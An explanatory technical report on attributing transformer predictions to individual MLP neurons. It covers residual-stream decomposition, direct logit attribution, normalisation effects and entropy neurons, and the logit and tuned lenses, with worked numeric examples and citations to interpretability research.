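# Attributing transformer outputs to single neurons along the residual stream

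## What neurons write into the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Much of this computation is addition. A very large number of small units, called neurons, each add a vector to a running total, and the final total determines the probabilities. Neuron-level attribution is the attempt to measure how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers use it, for instance, to find where a model stores a fact before they try to edit that fact, or to check which intermediate steps led to an answer.

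### From tokens to probabilities

The model splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The model then keeps one vector of this size at every token position and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, passes it through a fixed linear map and delivers the result to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, often called a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time.

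Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update for layer *l* in two lines. With *a* for the attention output and *m* for the MLP output, they come to

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l}, \qquad x^{l} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + m^{l}.$$

The vector *x* is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture, describing the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever a sublayer adds stays in the sum unless a later sublayer adds something that cancels it.

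The model normalises the vector before each sublayer and again after the last layer. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives a four-token example in which logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Adding the same amount to all four logits leaves these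 probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Normalisation is the one awkward part of this picture, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and so on every component at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that all the rest of LayerNorm is a fixed affine map, which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. What remains is a single scalar. If *s* is the value of the final divisor on a given prompt, then, leaving constant terms aside,

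$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(x^{0} + \sum_{l} a^{l} + \sum_{l} m^{l}\Big)W_U .$$

For that prompt the equation is exact. It stops being exact as soon as somebody removes a component, since *s* then changes too.

### An MLP as a sum of neuron writes

The MLP of an older model such as GPT-2 has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix produces one number for each hidden unit, the nonlinear function *g* acts on each number separately, and the second matrix maps the results back to the size of the residual stream. Written out unit by unit, with $\hat{x}$ for the normalised input and bias terms left aside, this is

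$$n_u = g(w_{\text{in},u}\cdot \hat{x}), \qquad m = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}.$$

In this report, a neuron is one such hidden unit, taken after the nonlinearity and before the projection back. The number $n_u$ is its activation. The neuron adds the product $n_u w_{\text{out},u}$, called its write, to the residual stream. Training fixes the output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$ and only the activation varies from input to input, so the neuron can only write along the line through that vector. For example, in a three-dimensional toy model, a neuron with the output vector (0.5, −1, 0) writes (1, −2, 0) when its activation is 2 and nothing when its activation is 0.

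In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known interpretation of this sum. They call a neuron's input vector a key and its output vector a value. Each key matches certain patterns in the text, the activation measures how good the match is, and the layer returns the sum of the values, weighted by their activations. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 random keys, an annotator read the 25 text prefixes from the training data that activated it most and noted any pattern shared by at least three of them. Annotators found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as prefixes that end in "substitutes". In the higher layers they were more often topical, and one key in the last layer responded to text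 about television shows.

For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the output embedding matrix and compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the key. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched in up to 3.5% of cases in higher layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the effect is real, but the great majority of neurons show no match even in the top layers. The evidence on keys is also limited, because the annotators saw only the strongest activations. They found 3.6 patterns per key on average, an early hint that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

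In the same experiments, a layer typically combined hundreds of values to produce its output, although the memory picture can suggest that the model looks up one entry and returns it. Between 10% and 50% of the layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least about 68% of the examples, the top token of the layer's output differed from the top token of every value in it. Any attribution method for such a layer has to divide the credit among many writes, and the output it explains may resemble none of them.

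*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a second key-value reading alongside the first, in which the whole vector of activations is one key and the second matrix maps it to one value. This reading suits methods that edit a model's weights, but it gives individual neurons no value of their own, so attribution to neurons needs the version of Geva and colleagues.

### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

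Geva and colleagues worked with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, so their activations could not be negative. Most current models have a different MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), by Noam Shazeer, replaced the first matrix and its nonlinearity with two matrices whose results the model multiplies together. Why this helps is still unclear: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood and recalls that Shazeer himself credited "divine benevolence". In SwiGLU, the variant that Llama and Qwen models use, the activation of one neuron is

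$$n = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot \hat{x})\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gated neuron therefore has two input vectors and one output vector, or two keys for one value if we treat it as a memory. The first factor behaves roughly like a switch, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to *z* for large positive ones. The second factor can take any sign. If the gate input is 2, Swish gives 1.76. Multiplying this by a second dot product of 1.5 gives an activation of 2.64. If the second dot product is −1.5, the activation is −2.64, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. The first factor can also be slightly negative. A gate input of −1 gives −0.27, which reverses the sign of the second factor when the two are multiplied.

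Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the weights of gated neurons in 12 models and examined a few of the neurons closely. One neuron near the end of OLMo-7B, an open model, promotes the token "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. The contexts that produce a neuron's most positive and most negative activations can have little in common. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports a neuron whose activation reached +2.76 on program code full of comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city".

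The sign of a neuron's activation also has no meaning by itself. As Gerstner and Schütze note, reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the activation's sign but doesn't change what the neuron writes. A ranking of neurons by raw activation would thus depend partly on which sign training happened to produce, and would miss every neuron that makes a large contribution with a negative activation. The sign still carries information when one compares the same neuron across inputs. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) selects neurons whose average activation is positive on correct chains of reasoning and negative on incorrect ones, or the reverse, which no neuron in a ReLU network could satisfy because ReLU activations are never negative.

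The two input vectors of a gated neuron are usually close to orthogonal, but Gerstner and Schütze found that they often pick out the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). In what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, a neuron with these two input vectors activates strongly and positively only where both entries of its input are large and positive, a narrower region than either vector alone would pick out.

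### Neurons, residual coordinates and "attention neurons"

Papers use "neuron" for at least three objects. The counts below are for Llama-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

| Object | What it is | How many | Own nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP sublayer | 11,008 per layer, 352,256 in all | Yes |
| Residual coordinate | One entry of the residual stream vector | 4,096 at each position | No |
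| Attention neuron | One column of a head's output matrix | 128 per head, 131,072 in all | No |

Yu and Ananiadou defined attention neurons to compare attention and MLP sublayers unit by unit. A head multiplies the vector at each earlier position by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. They treat each column of the output matrix as an output vector and the matching row of the value matrix as its key. The final state is then a sum of the embedding, the MLP writes and the attention columns, with each column counted once for every position its head draws on. For a ten-token prompt in Llama-7B, that sum has about 1.66 million terms.

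The arithmetic is correct, but attention neurons lack a privileged basis, which is a set of axes made special by a nonlinearity acting on them. The path from the value matrix to the output matrix is linear, so one could insert any rotation after the first and undo it before the second. The head would compute the same function with a different set of columns. In an MLP, the nonlinearity between the two matrices prevents this. For example, if two hidden units have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be independently meaningful than arbitrary directions. The architecture doesn't guarantee that they are, as polysemantic neurons show.

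In principle, individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, because every sublayer accesses the stream through full matrices. One could rotate the stream, adjust all those matrices to match, and obtain the same model with different coordinates.

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If no axes were special, such extremes would be spread over all coordinates. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause by replacing it with a version that treats all axes alike, which left the outliers in place. They then trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the original,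 and the outliers disappeared from the stream. The model therefore doesn't need special coordinates. They look like a side effect of training, and the researchers provisionally attribute them to the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately.

The choice of unit has large practical consequences. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in this case the agreement of verbs with their subjects. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP's output. The privileged basis is their proposed explanation, which fits the result well, though the comparison alone does not prove it. (Features from separately trained networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, are a rival to both.)

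### The trajectory and the question of attribution

At each token position, the residual stream starts as the embedding, and each sublayer updates it to a new state. The sequence of these states is the trajectory, and the change from one state to the next is a step. Llama-7B has 64 sublayers, so its trajectory at each position has 65 states. Each of its MLP steps is the sum of 11,008 neuron writes.

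Applying the unembedding matrix to any intermediate state shows which tokens it favours so far. Benz and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape", at layer 39, and three layers later "South" ranked first. The states show when the answer emerged but not which neurons produced it, because a vector with a few thousand entries does not determine the hundreds of thousands of writes that went into it.

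Attribution gives each neuron a score for its contribution to one output on one prompt. The output is usually a token's logit, its probability, or the difference between its logit and that of a rival token. Scoring is difficult because later sublayers respond to what a neuron writes. If they didn't, the write would simply pass down the stream to the unembedding matrix, and the score would be easy to find. Suppose a neuron's write is orthogonal to the unembedding vector of "Paris" but switches on a later neuron that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". The first neuron could reasonably be scored 0, because it adds nothing to the logit directly, or 3, because the logit would be 3 lower without it.

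To test a score, researchers commonly use ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation by zero, by its average or by its value on another input, and running the model again. The main candidates for the score are these:

- The direct contribution is the amount that the neuron's own write adds to the output, with every later component held fixed.
- A layer-by-layer score compares the predictions one would get from the residual stream just before and just after the write joins it.
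- The share in a step is the part of a sublayer's change to the residual stream that the neuron's write accounts for.
- The total effect is the neuron's influence on the output by all routes, including later components that respond to its write.
- A score by way of later neurons gives a neuron credit for helping to activate others whose writes raise the output.

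## The direct contribution of a neuron to the output

The simplest attribution score, called direct logit attribution, measures only what a neuron's write adds directly to the output. The final state is a sum of writes, so each logit is a sum with one term per write.

### From a sum of writes to a sum of scores

Let $x$ be the final state at the last token position and $s$ its root mean square, by which RMSNorm divides. Let $u_A$ be the unembedding vector of token A, with the learned scaling of the final normalisation already multiplied in. If $x$ is the sum of writes $w_c$, where $c$ runs over the embedding, the attention heads and all the neurons, then

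$$\text{logit}_A = \frac{x\cdot u_A}{s} = \sum_c \frac{w_c\cdot u_A}{s}.$$

A neuron with activation $n_i$ and output vector $w_{\text{out},i}$ contributes the term

$$\frac{n_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_A)}{s},$$

which is its direct score. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues give the formula without $s$. All writes at one position share the same $s$, so leaving it out changes the size of the scores but not their order.

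The dot product in the numerator depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt. One run of the model then gives the activations and the scale. In Llama-7B, this is enough to score all 352,256 neurons at the last position, whereas ablating them one at a time would take a further run for each. The score also has the correct sign when a gated neuron's activation is negative. If the activation is −2.64 and the neuron's output vector has a dot product of −0.5 with $u_A$, the neuron adds 1.32 to the logit before the division by $s$.

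The formula needs one more factor in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each MLP sublayer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Neurons in the other experts write nothing for that token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) explains that the layer multiplies the output of each selected expert by a routing weight. A neuron with an activation of 2 in an expert with a routing weight of 0.3 therefore writes 0.6 times its output vector.

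Direct scores satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores of all the writes add up exactly to the logit. But interpreting a neuron's score as the amount the logit would lose without that neuron assumes that $s$ would have stayed the same.

### Why researchers usually score a difference between two logits

A single logit is a poor target because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A neuron that adds 2 to every logit gets a direct score of 2 for the correct token but changes no probabilities. If the target is instead the logit of token A minus that of a rival token B, the neuron's score is correctly 0. The formula stays the same except that $u_A - u_B$ replaces $u_A$.

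A logit difference also isolates what makes the model favor one token over another. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, ran GPT-2 Small on "A report about the Impressionists". The model gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1 (the natural logarithm of their ratio). A component that promotes verbs in general would score highly on the logit of "has", but its contribution cancels in the difference because it does not help decide between singular and plural. Ferrando and colleagues divided the difference among the words of the prompt instead of among neurons, and their method credited "report", the word the verb has to agree with. Three other methods, based on gradients or on deleting words, did not pick out "report" and disagreed with each other.

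The result depends on the choice of rival. A neuron that raises "has" and "have" equally scores 0 even if it makes both far more likely than any noun. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) avoids choosing a rival by subtracting the average of all logits from each one. This also removes any shift common to all tokens, but the average gives thousands of implausible tokens the same weight as the few serious candidates. Log-probability weights the candidates more sensibly, but it isn't linear in the logits, so it doesn't split into one term per write.

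### What a frozen scale hides

Suppose a residual stream has four coordinates, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for token A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for token B. The final state is (4, 2, 4, 8). The mean of its squared entries is 25, so the scale is 5. Dividing by the scale gives logits of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, a difference of 0.4.

Suppose one neuron wrote (3, 0, 0, 0). Its direct score is 3/5 = 0.6. Without that vector, the state is (1, 2, 4, 8) and the scale falls to about 4.61, which gives a difference of −0.22. Removing the neuron therefore lowers the difference by about 0.62, which is close to the direct score.

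Now suppose another neuron wrote (0, 0, 0, 8). Its direct score is 0 for both tokens. But without it the state is (4, 2, 4, 0), the scale falls to 3, and the logits rise to 1.33 and 0.67, so the difference between them grows from 0.4 to 0.67. If A and B were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of A would rise from 60% to 66%. The neuron has this effect because it makes the final vector longer, and dividing by the larger scale brings all the logits closer together.

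Rushing and Nanda derive an exact formula for this effect. Suppose that an ablation changes the scale from $s$ to $s'$ and changes a component's direct score by $\Delta D$, while everything else in the final state stays the same. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta D.$$

The formula also holds for logit differences. For the neuron that wrote (0, 0, 0, 8), the first term is (5/3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.27 and the second is 0. For the neuron that wrote (3, 0, 0, 0), the terms are 0.03 and −0.65. Here, the rescaling of what remains slightly offsets the loss of the write but also enlarges that loss.

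Rushing and Nanda measured the change of scale in Pythia-160M, a small open model in which only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow a last-layer head. For one such head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They tentatively suggest that components which favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive.

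### Entropy neurons

Trained models contain neurons that behave much like the one that wrote (0, 0, 0, 8). Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found these neurons in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, and named them entropy neurons (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). The entropy of a prediction is high when many tokens share the probability and low when one token has most of it. Raising the activation of entropy neurons changed the entropy more than raising the activation of other neurons.

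Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They searched the last MLP layer for neurons with a long output vector whose dot products with the unembedding vectors hardly vary from token to token. Such a neuron moves all logits by about the same amount. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a long output vector should have shrunk if it had no use. They selected six such neurons in GPT-2 Small.

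They then decomposed the unembedding matrix into orthogonal directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions, and the amplification drops to almost nothing around the 755th. The last dozen or so form what they call an effective null space, in which a vector can be long and still have almost no effect on the logits. All six neurons write almost entirely into it. In the four-coordinate example, the third and fourth coordinates are the null space.

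To measure the role of the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at its average activation and computed the output twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with it held at its original value. They recorded the absolute change in the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after a neuron in the last layer, so the rescaling must account for any gap between the two results. On 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small showed no significant gap. The gap was large for the entropy neurons, and for some of them the effect with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the full effect.

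They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They used less text for the larger models, with 30 sequences of 256 tokens for Llama 2 7B. Entropy neurons appeared in every model, but their strength differed. Rescaling explained about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Each percentage is one minus the ratio of two average absolute changes, so it is not strictly a share and would be negative for a neuron whose rescaling partly cancels its direct effect.

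It is unclear why the models differ. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, a training method that randomly sets some entries to zero. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M, and the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than the one trained without it. This comparison covers a single pair of small models and shows only that dropout enlarges the null space, which these neurons write to.

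The neurons seem to work as a hedge. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the model can predict each token by copying and becomes very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat, the entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, it fell by up to 20%.

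Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing the normalisation. They replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the models until their loss was only slightly higher than before. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without normalisation. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but intact normalisation also showed a weaker effect than the original, so fine-tuning explains part of the reduction, but only removing the normalisation eliminated the effect. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues doubt that disabling the entropy neurons fully explains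 this overconfidence.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that fixing 30 entropy neurons at their average values consistently lowered the entropy of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, while fixing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in models before and after they are trained to be assistants, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the models' confidence differs. However, this comparison is based on weights, and the same neurons could still activate differently after training.

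*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. Ablating entropy neurons changed whether the model followed the prompt or its memory, and did so more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons. Dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change which token ranks first, so if the model always chose the top-ranked token, some of the ablated neurons must also have influenced particular logits directly.

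### Freezing or linearising the normalisation

Most researchers freeze the scale, as the direct score does. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Over 1,000 sequences, they compared each head's direct score for the correct token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed the scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the model without normalisation it was exactly 0. The 49% may overstate the problem for most uses, because they scored a single logit. Rescaling moves all the logits together, so part of that movement would cancel in a logit difference.

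The meaning of "direct effect" also varies between papers. Stolfo and colleagues use it for the result with the scale held fixed, and Baroni and colleagues for the result with the scale recomputed. The neuron that wrote (0, 0, 0, 8) has a direct effect on the logit difference of 0 in the first sense and −0.27 in the second.

A first-order linearisation lets the scale respond. One computes how fast the output changes as a write grows by a tiny amount, and applies that rate to the whole write. For RMSNorm and a write $w$, with $u = u_A - u_B$, the score is

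$$\frac{1}{s}\left(w\cdot u - \frac{(x\cdot w)(x\cdot u)}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary direct score. The second corrects for the change in the length of $x$, and it is large when the write points in the same direction as the final state. Both terms are proportional to $w$, so the relative error from freezing the scale doesn't disappear for a single neuron merely because its write is smaller than a whole head's.

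The table shows the results of the three calculations for the four-coordinate example, where the rest of the model wrote (1, 2, 4, 0). A positive number means the write raises the logit of A relative to the logit of B.

| Write | Frozen scale | First-order linearisation | Removal with recomputed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.617 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8) | 0 | −0.256 | −0.267 |
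| (1, 2, 4, 0) | −0.200 | −0.296 | −0.302 |
| Sum | 0.400 | 0 | 0.048 |

The linearisation detects the neuron that the frozen scale misses. It does slightly worse on (3, 0, 0, 0) because the rate it uses is valid only at the beginning of the removal. The difference is positive then, so a smaller scale increases it, but by the end it is negative and a smaller scale makes it more negative.

Linearised scores also lose conservation, because they always add up to 0. Multiplying the whole final state by 1.01 leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the rates for all the writes must cancel. Only the frozen scores add up to the logit difference of 0.4, so they are the natural choice for dividing up a prediction. The linearisation is better suited to finding neurons that act through the scale.

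The version a paper uses is not always obvious. Herbst and colleagues describe direct logit attribution as relying on a first-order linearisation around the final state. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from the same linearisation but replaces the matrix of derivatives with the identity matrix. This drops the scale and the correction term, leaving a plain dot product between the write and the unembedding vector.

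One can also report the two influences separately. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) compares the log-odds of an answer on two kinds of input and splits their ratio into a factor from the writes and a factor from the scale. For the removal of (0, 0, 0, 8), this gives a factor of 1 from the writes and 5/3 from the scale, which describes the neuron exactly. The method works less well for the removal of (3, 0, 0, 0), which turns the difference negative. A negative ratio has no logarithm, so the two factors can no longer be added on a log scale.

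An informal online post proposes scoring "landed writes" instead. A landed write is a write after a later sublayer's normalisation has divided it by the scale and multiplied it by the learned gain. The post reports that in Mistral 7B, normalisation multiplies a write in layer 2 by 176 on average and one in layer 31 by 5.8, which would give the earlier write about 30 times the weight. Nobody has reviewed these measurements, and the post describes the method as "causally naive" because it records which units wrote what, but not why or what would happen without them.

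The large factors apply to the temporary copy of the stream that each sublayer normalises, while the stream itself keeps the original write. If a neuron writes (3, 0, 0, 0) into an empty stream, the scale is 1.5 and the next sublayer receives (2, 0, 0, 0). By the end of the four-coordinate example, the scale is 5 and the unembedding receives (0.6, 0, 0, 0) from the same write. At that last step, equal writes from layers 2 and 31 contribute equally, so for direct contributions the proposal reduces to the frozen-scale score. The author acknowledges in an implementation note that a write changes from layer to layer after it is added to the stream. The different scales do affect how much a write influences a particular later neuron.

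### Later components that respond to the write

A direct score excludes any effect a neuron has through later sublayers. For a neuron in the first layer of Llama-7B, there are 62 later sublayers. Neurons at earlier token positions get no direct score, because the model computes its prediction from the last position only. On a ten-token prompt, nine out of ten neuron activations can affect the prediction only through attention heads that move information to the last position.

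The network's later response can reverse the sign of a contribution. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compared frozen-scale attribution with a measure of how changes pass through the rest of the network. The two measures had opposite signs for one MLP sublayer in a Qwen2.5 model and one attention sublayer in a Llama 3.2 model.

Holding the normalisation fixed throughout the model does not remove this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output, then repeated the ablation with every normalisation scale frozen at its original value. Some later heads are known to partly compensate when the first group is missing. With the scales frozen, these heads still showed 81% of their usual increase, so they were mostly responding to the missing writes rather than to changes in normalisation. A score that includes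 such responses has to measure the neuron's total effect.

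## Measuring a neuron's contribution layer by layer

A layer-by-layer score measures how much a neuron's output changes the prediction at the point where it is added to the residual stream. Computing the score requires a way to turn an intermediate state into a prediction.

### The logit lens

The usual way is the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it:

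$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{Norm}(x^l)\,W_U.$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that predictions read from GPT-2's successive layers converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. The final state is the intermediate state plus everything that later sublayers add, so the lens in effect sets those additions to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer, although the model wasn't trained to stop there.

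Such a prediction can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information later layers depend on may never appear among the top tokens.

The lens is least reliable in early layers, and in some models it fails through most of the network. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. They also found that the lens was systematically biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gave some tokens too much probability and others too little, compared with the model's real output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By the same measure, the final outputs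 of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

One reason for the bias is that the average output of later sublayers isn't zero. The model can come to rely on this average as a constant, which the lens leaves out. Another is that the directions in which the stream varies most change gradually with depth, so the unembedding matrix, which fits the last layer, may decode earlier ones poorly. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem in Llama and Mistral models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Early states are easier to interpret with the embedding matrix, presumably because they are still close to the input token's embedding. The paper's visualisation tool therefore mixes the two matrices according to depth. At layer 8 of 32, it gives the embedding matrix a weight of 0.75 and the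 unembedding matrix 0.25.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens by training a small translator for each layer. It consists of a matrix and a constant vector, which they apply to the state before reading it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x^l + b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ can replace the average output of the skipped layers, and the matrix $A_l$ can map the directions used at layer *l* to those used at the final layer. Training keeps the model fixed. It starts from a translator that changes nothing and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final distribution. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

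*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the correct next token ranked first in 3.0% of cases with the logit lens and in 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the seventh layer, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and after the last layer both were 39.0%. With the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some depth in about 47% of cases, so in roughly 8% of cases later layers displaced a correct token that had ranked first. A neuron can therefore get credit for raising a token that is not the model's final prediction.

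A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so an early prediction may partly reflect what later layers usually do rather than what the state contains. Belrose and colleagues tested this by removing the directions that most influenced the lens from the model's own states, and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) examined whether the common words the tuned lens finds in early layers come from the lens's training, and concluded that they reflect the states themselves. With the logit lens, the early predictions in the same study were mostly rare tokens, probably just because the vocabulary contains so many of them.

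The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of yes/no questions with tuned lenses and found little change, but it used only 100 prompts and trained each lens once.

### The log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou turned the logit lens into a score for single neurons. For a write $v$ and a target token $w$, it is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(w\mid x+v) - \log p(w\mid x),$$

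where $p$ is the probability read from the state. For an MLP neuron, $x$ is the state after the attention sublayer of the same layer, before any neuron of the MLP has added its write. All neurons in one MLP therefore share the same starting point. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that raise the target's probability through their own writes value neurons, to distinguish them from query neurons, which help to activate them.

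The score is closely related to the direct contribution. For a small write, and leaving the normalisation aside, it is approximately

$$v\cdot\Big(u_w - \sum_t p_t\,u_t\Big),$$

with $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $p_t$ for its current probability. This is a direct score for a logit difference, where the rival is an average of all tokens, weighted by how likely each one looks at that layer. Nobody has to choose a rival by hand. But in early layers the weights come from the logit lens at its least reliable, so the target may be competing with tokens that the model never seriously considers.

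One of several simpler scores that Yu and Ananiadou considered is the increase in raw probability. Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had argued that this score is unfair to lower layers, because the same vector adds far less probability when the token's probability is still low. To compare raw probability with log probability, Yu and Ananiadou drew a straight line from the embedding to the final state and measured the correct token's probability at 61 evenly spaced points. In Llama-7B, the average log probability rose almost linearly over the first two thirds of the line and more slowly after that. Raw probability was close to linear only in the last third.

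They reject activation size because a very active neuron may be promoting a rival token. They also reject the norm of the output vector because it doesn't show which tokens the vector favours, and a long vector may shift all logits by the same amount. Another candidate is the probability computed from the output vector alone. This is close to direct logit attribution, but it gives a vector the same score whatever the model was already predicting.

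### The missing normalisation

Yu and Ananiadou's published formulas multiply the state by the unembedding matrix without normalising it first. Their formula for the model's final output also omits this step, although GPT2-large and Llama-7B both normalise the final state. The omission may therefore be shorthand, and it is unclear from the paper whether the reported scores were computed with normalisation.

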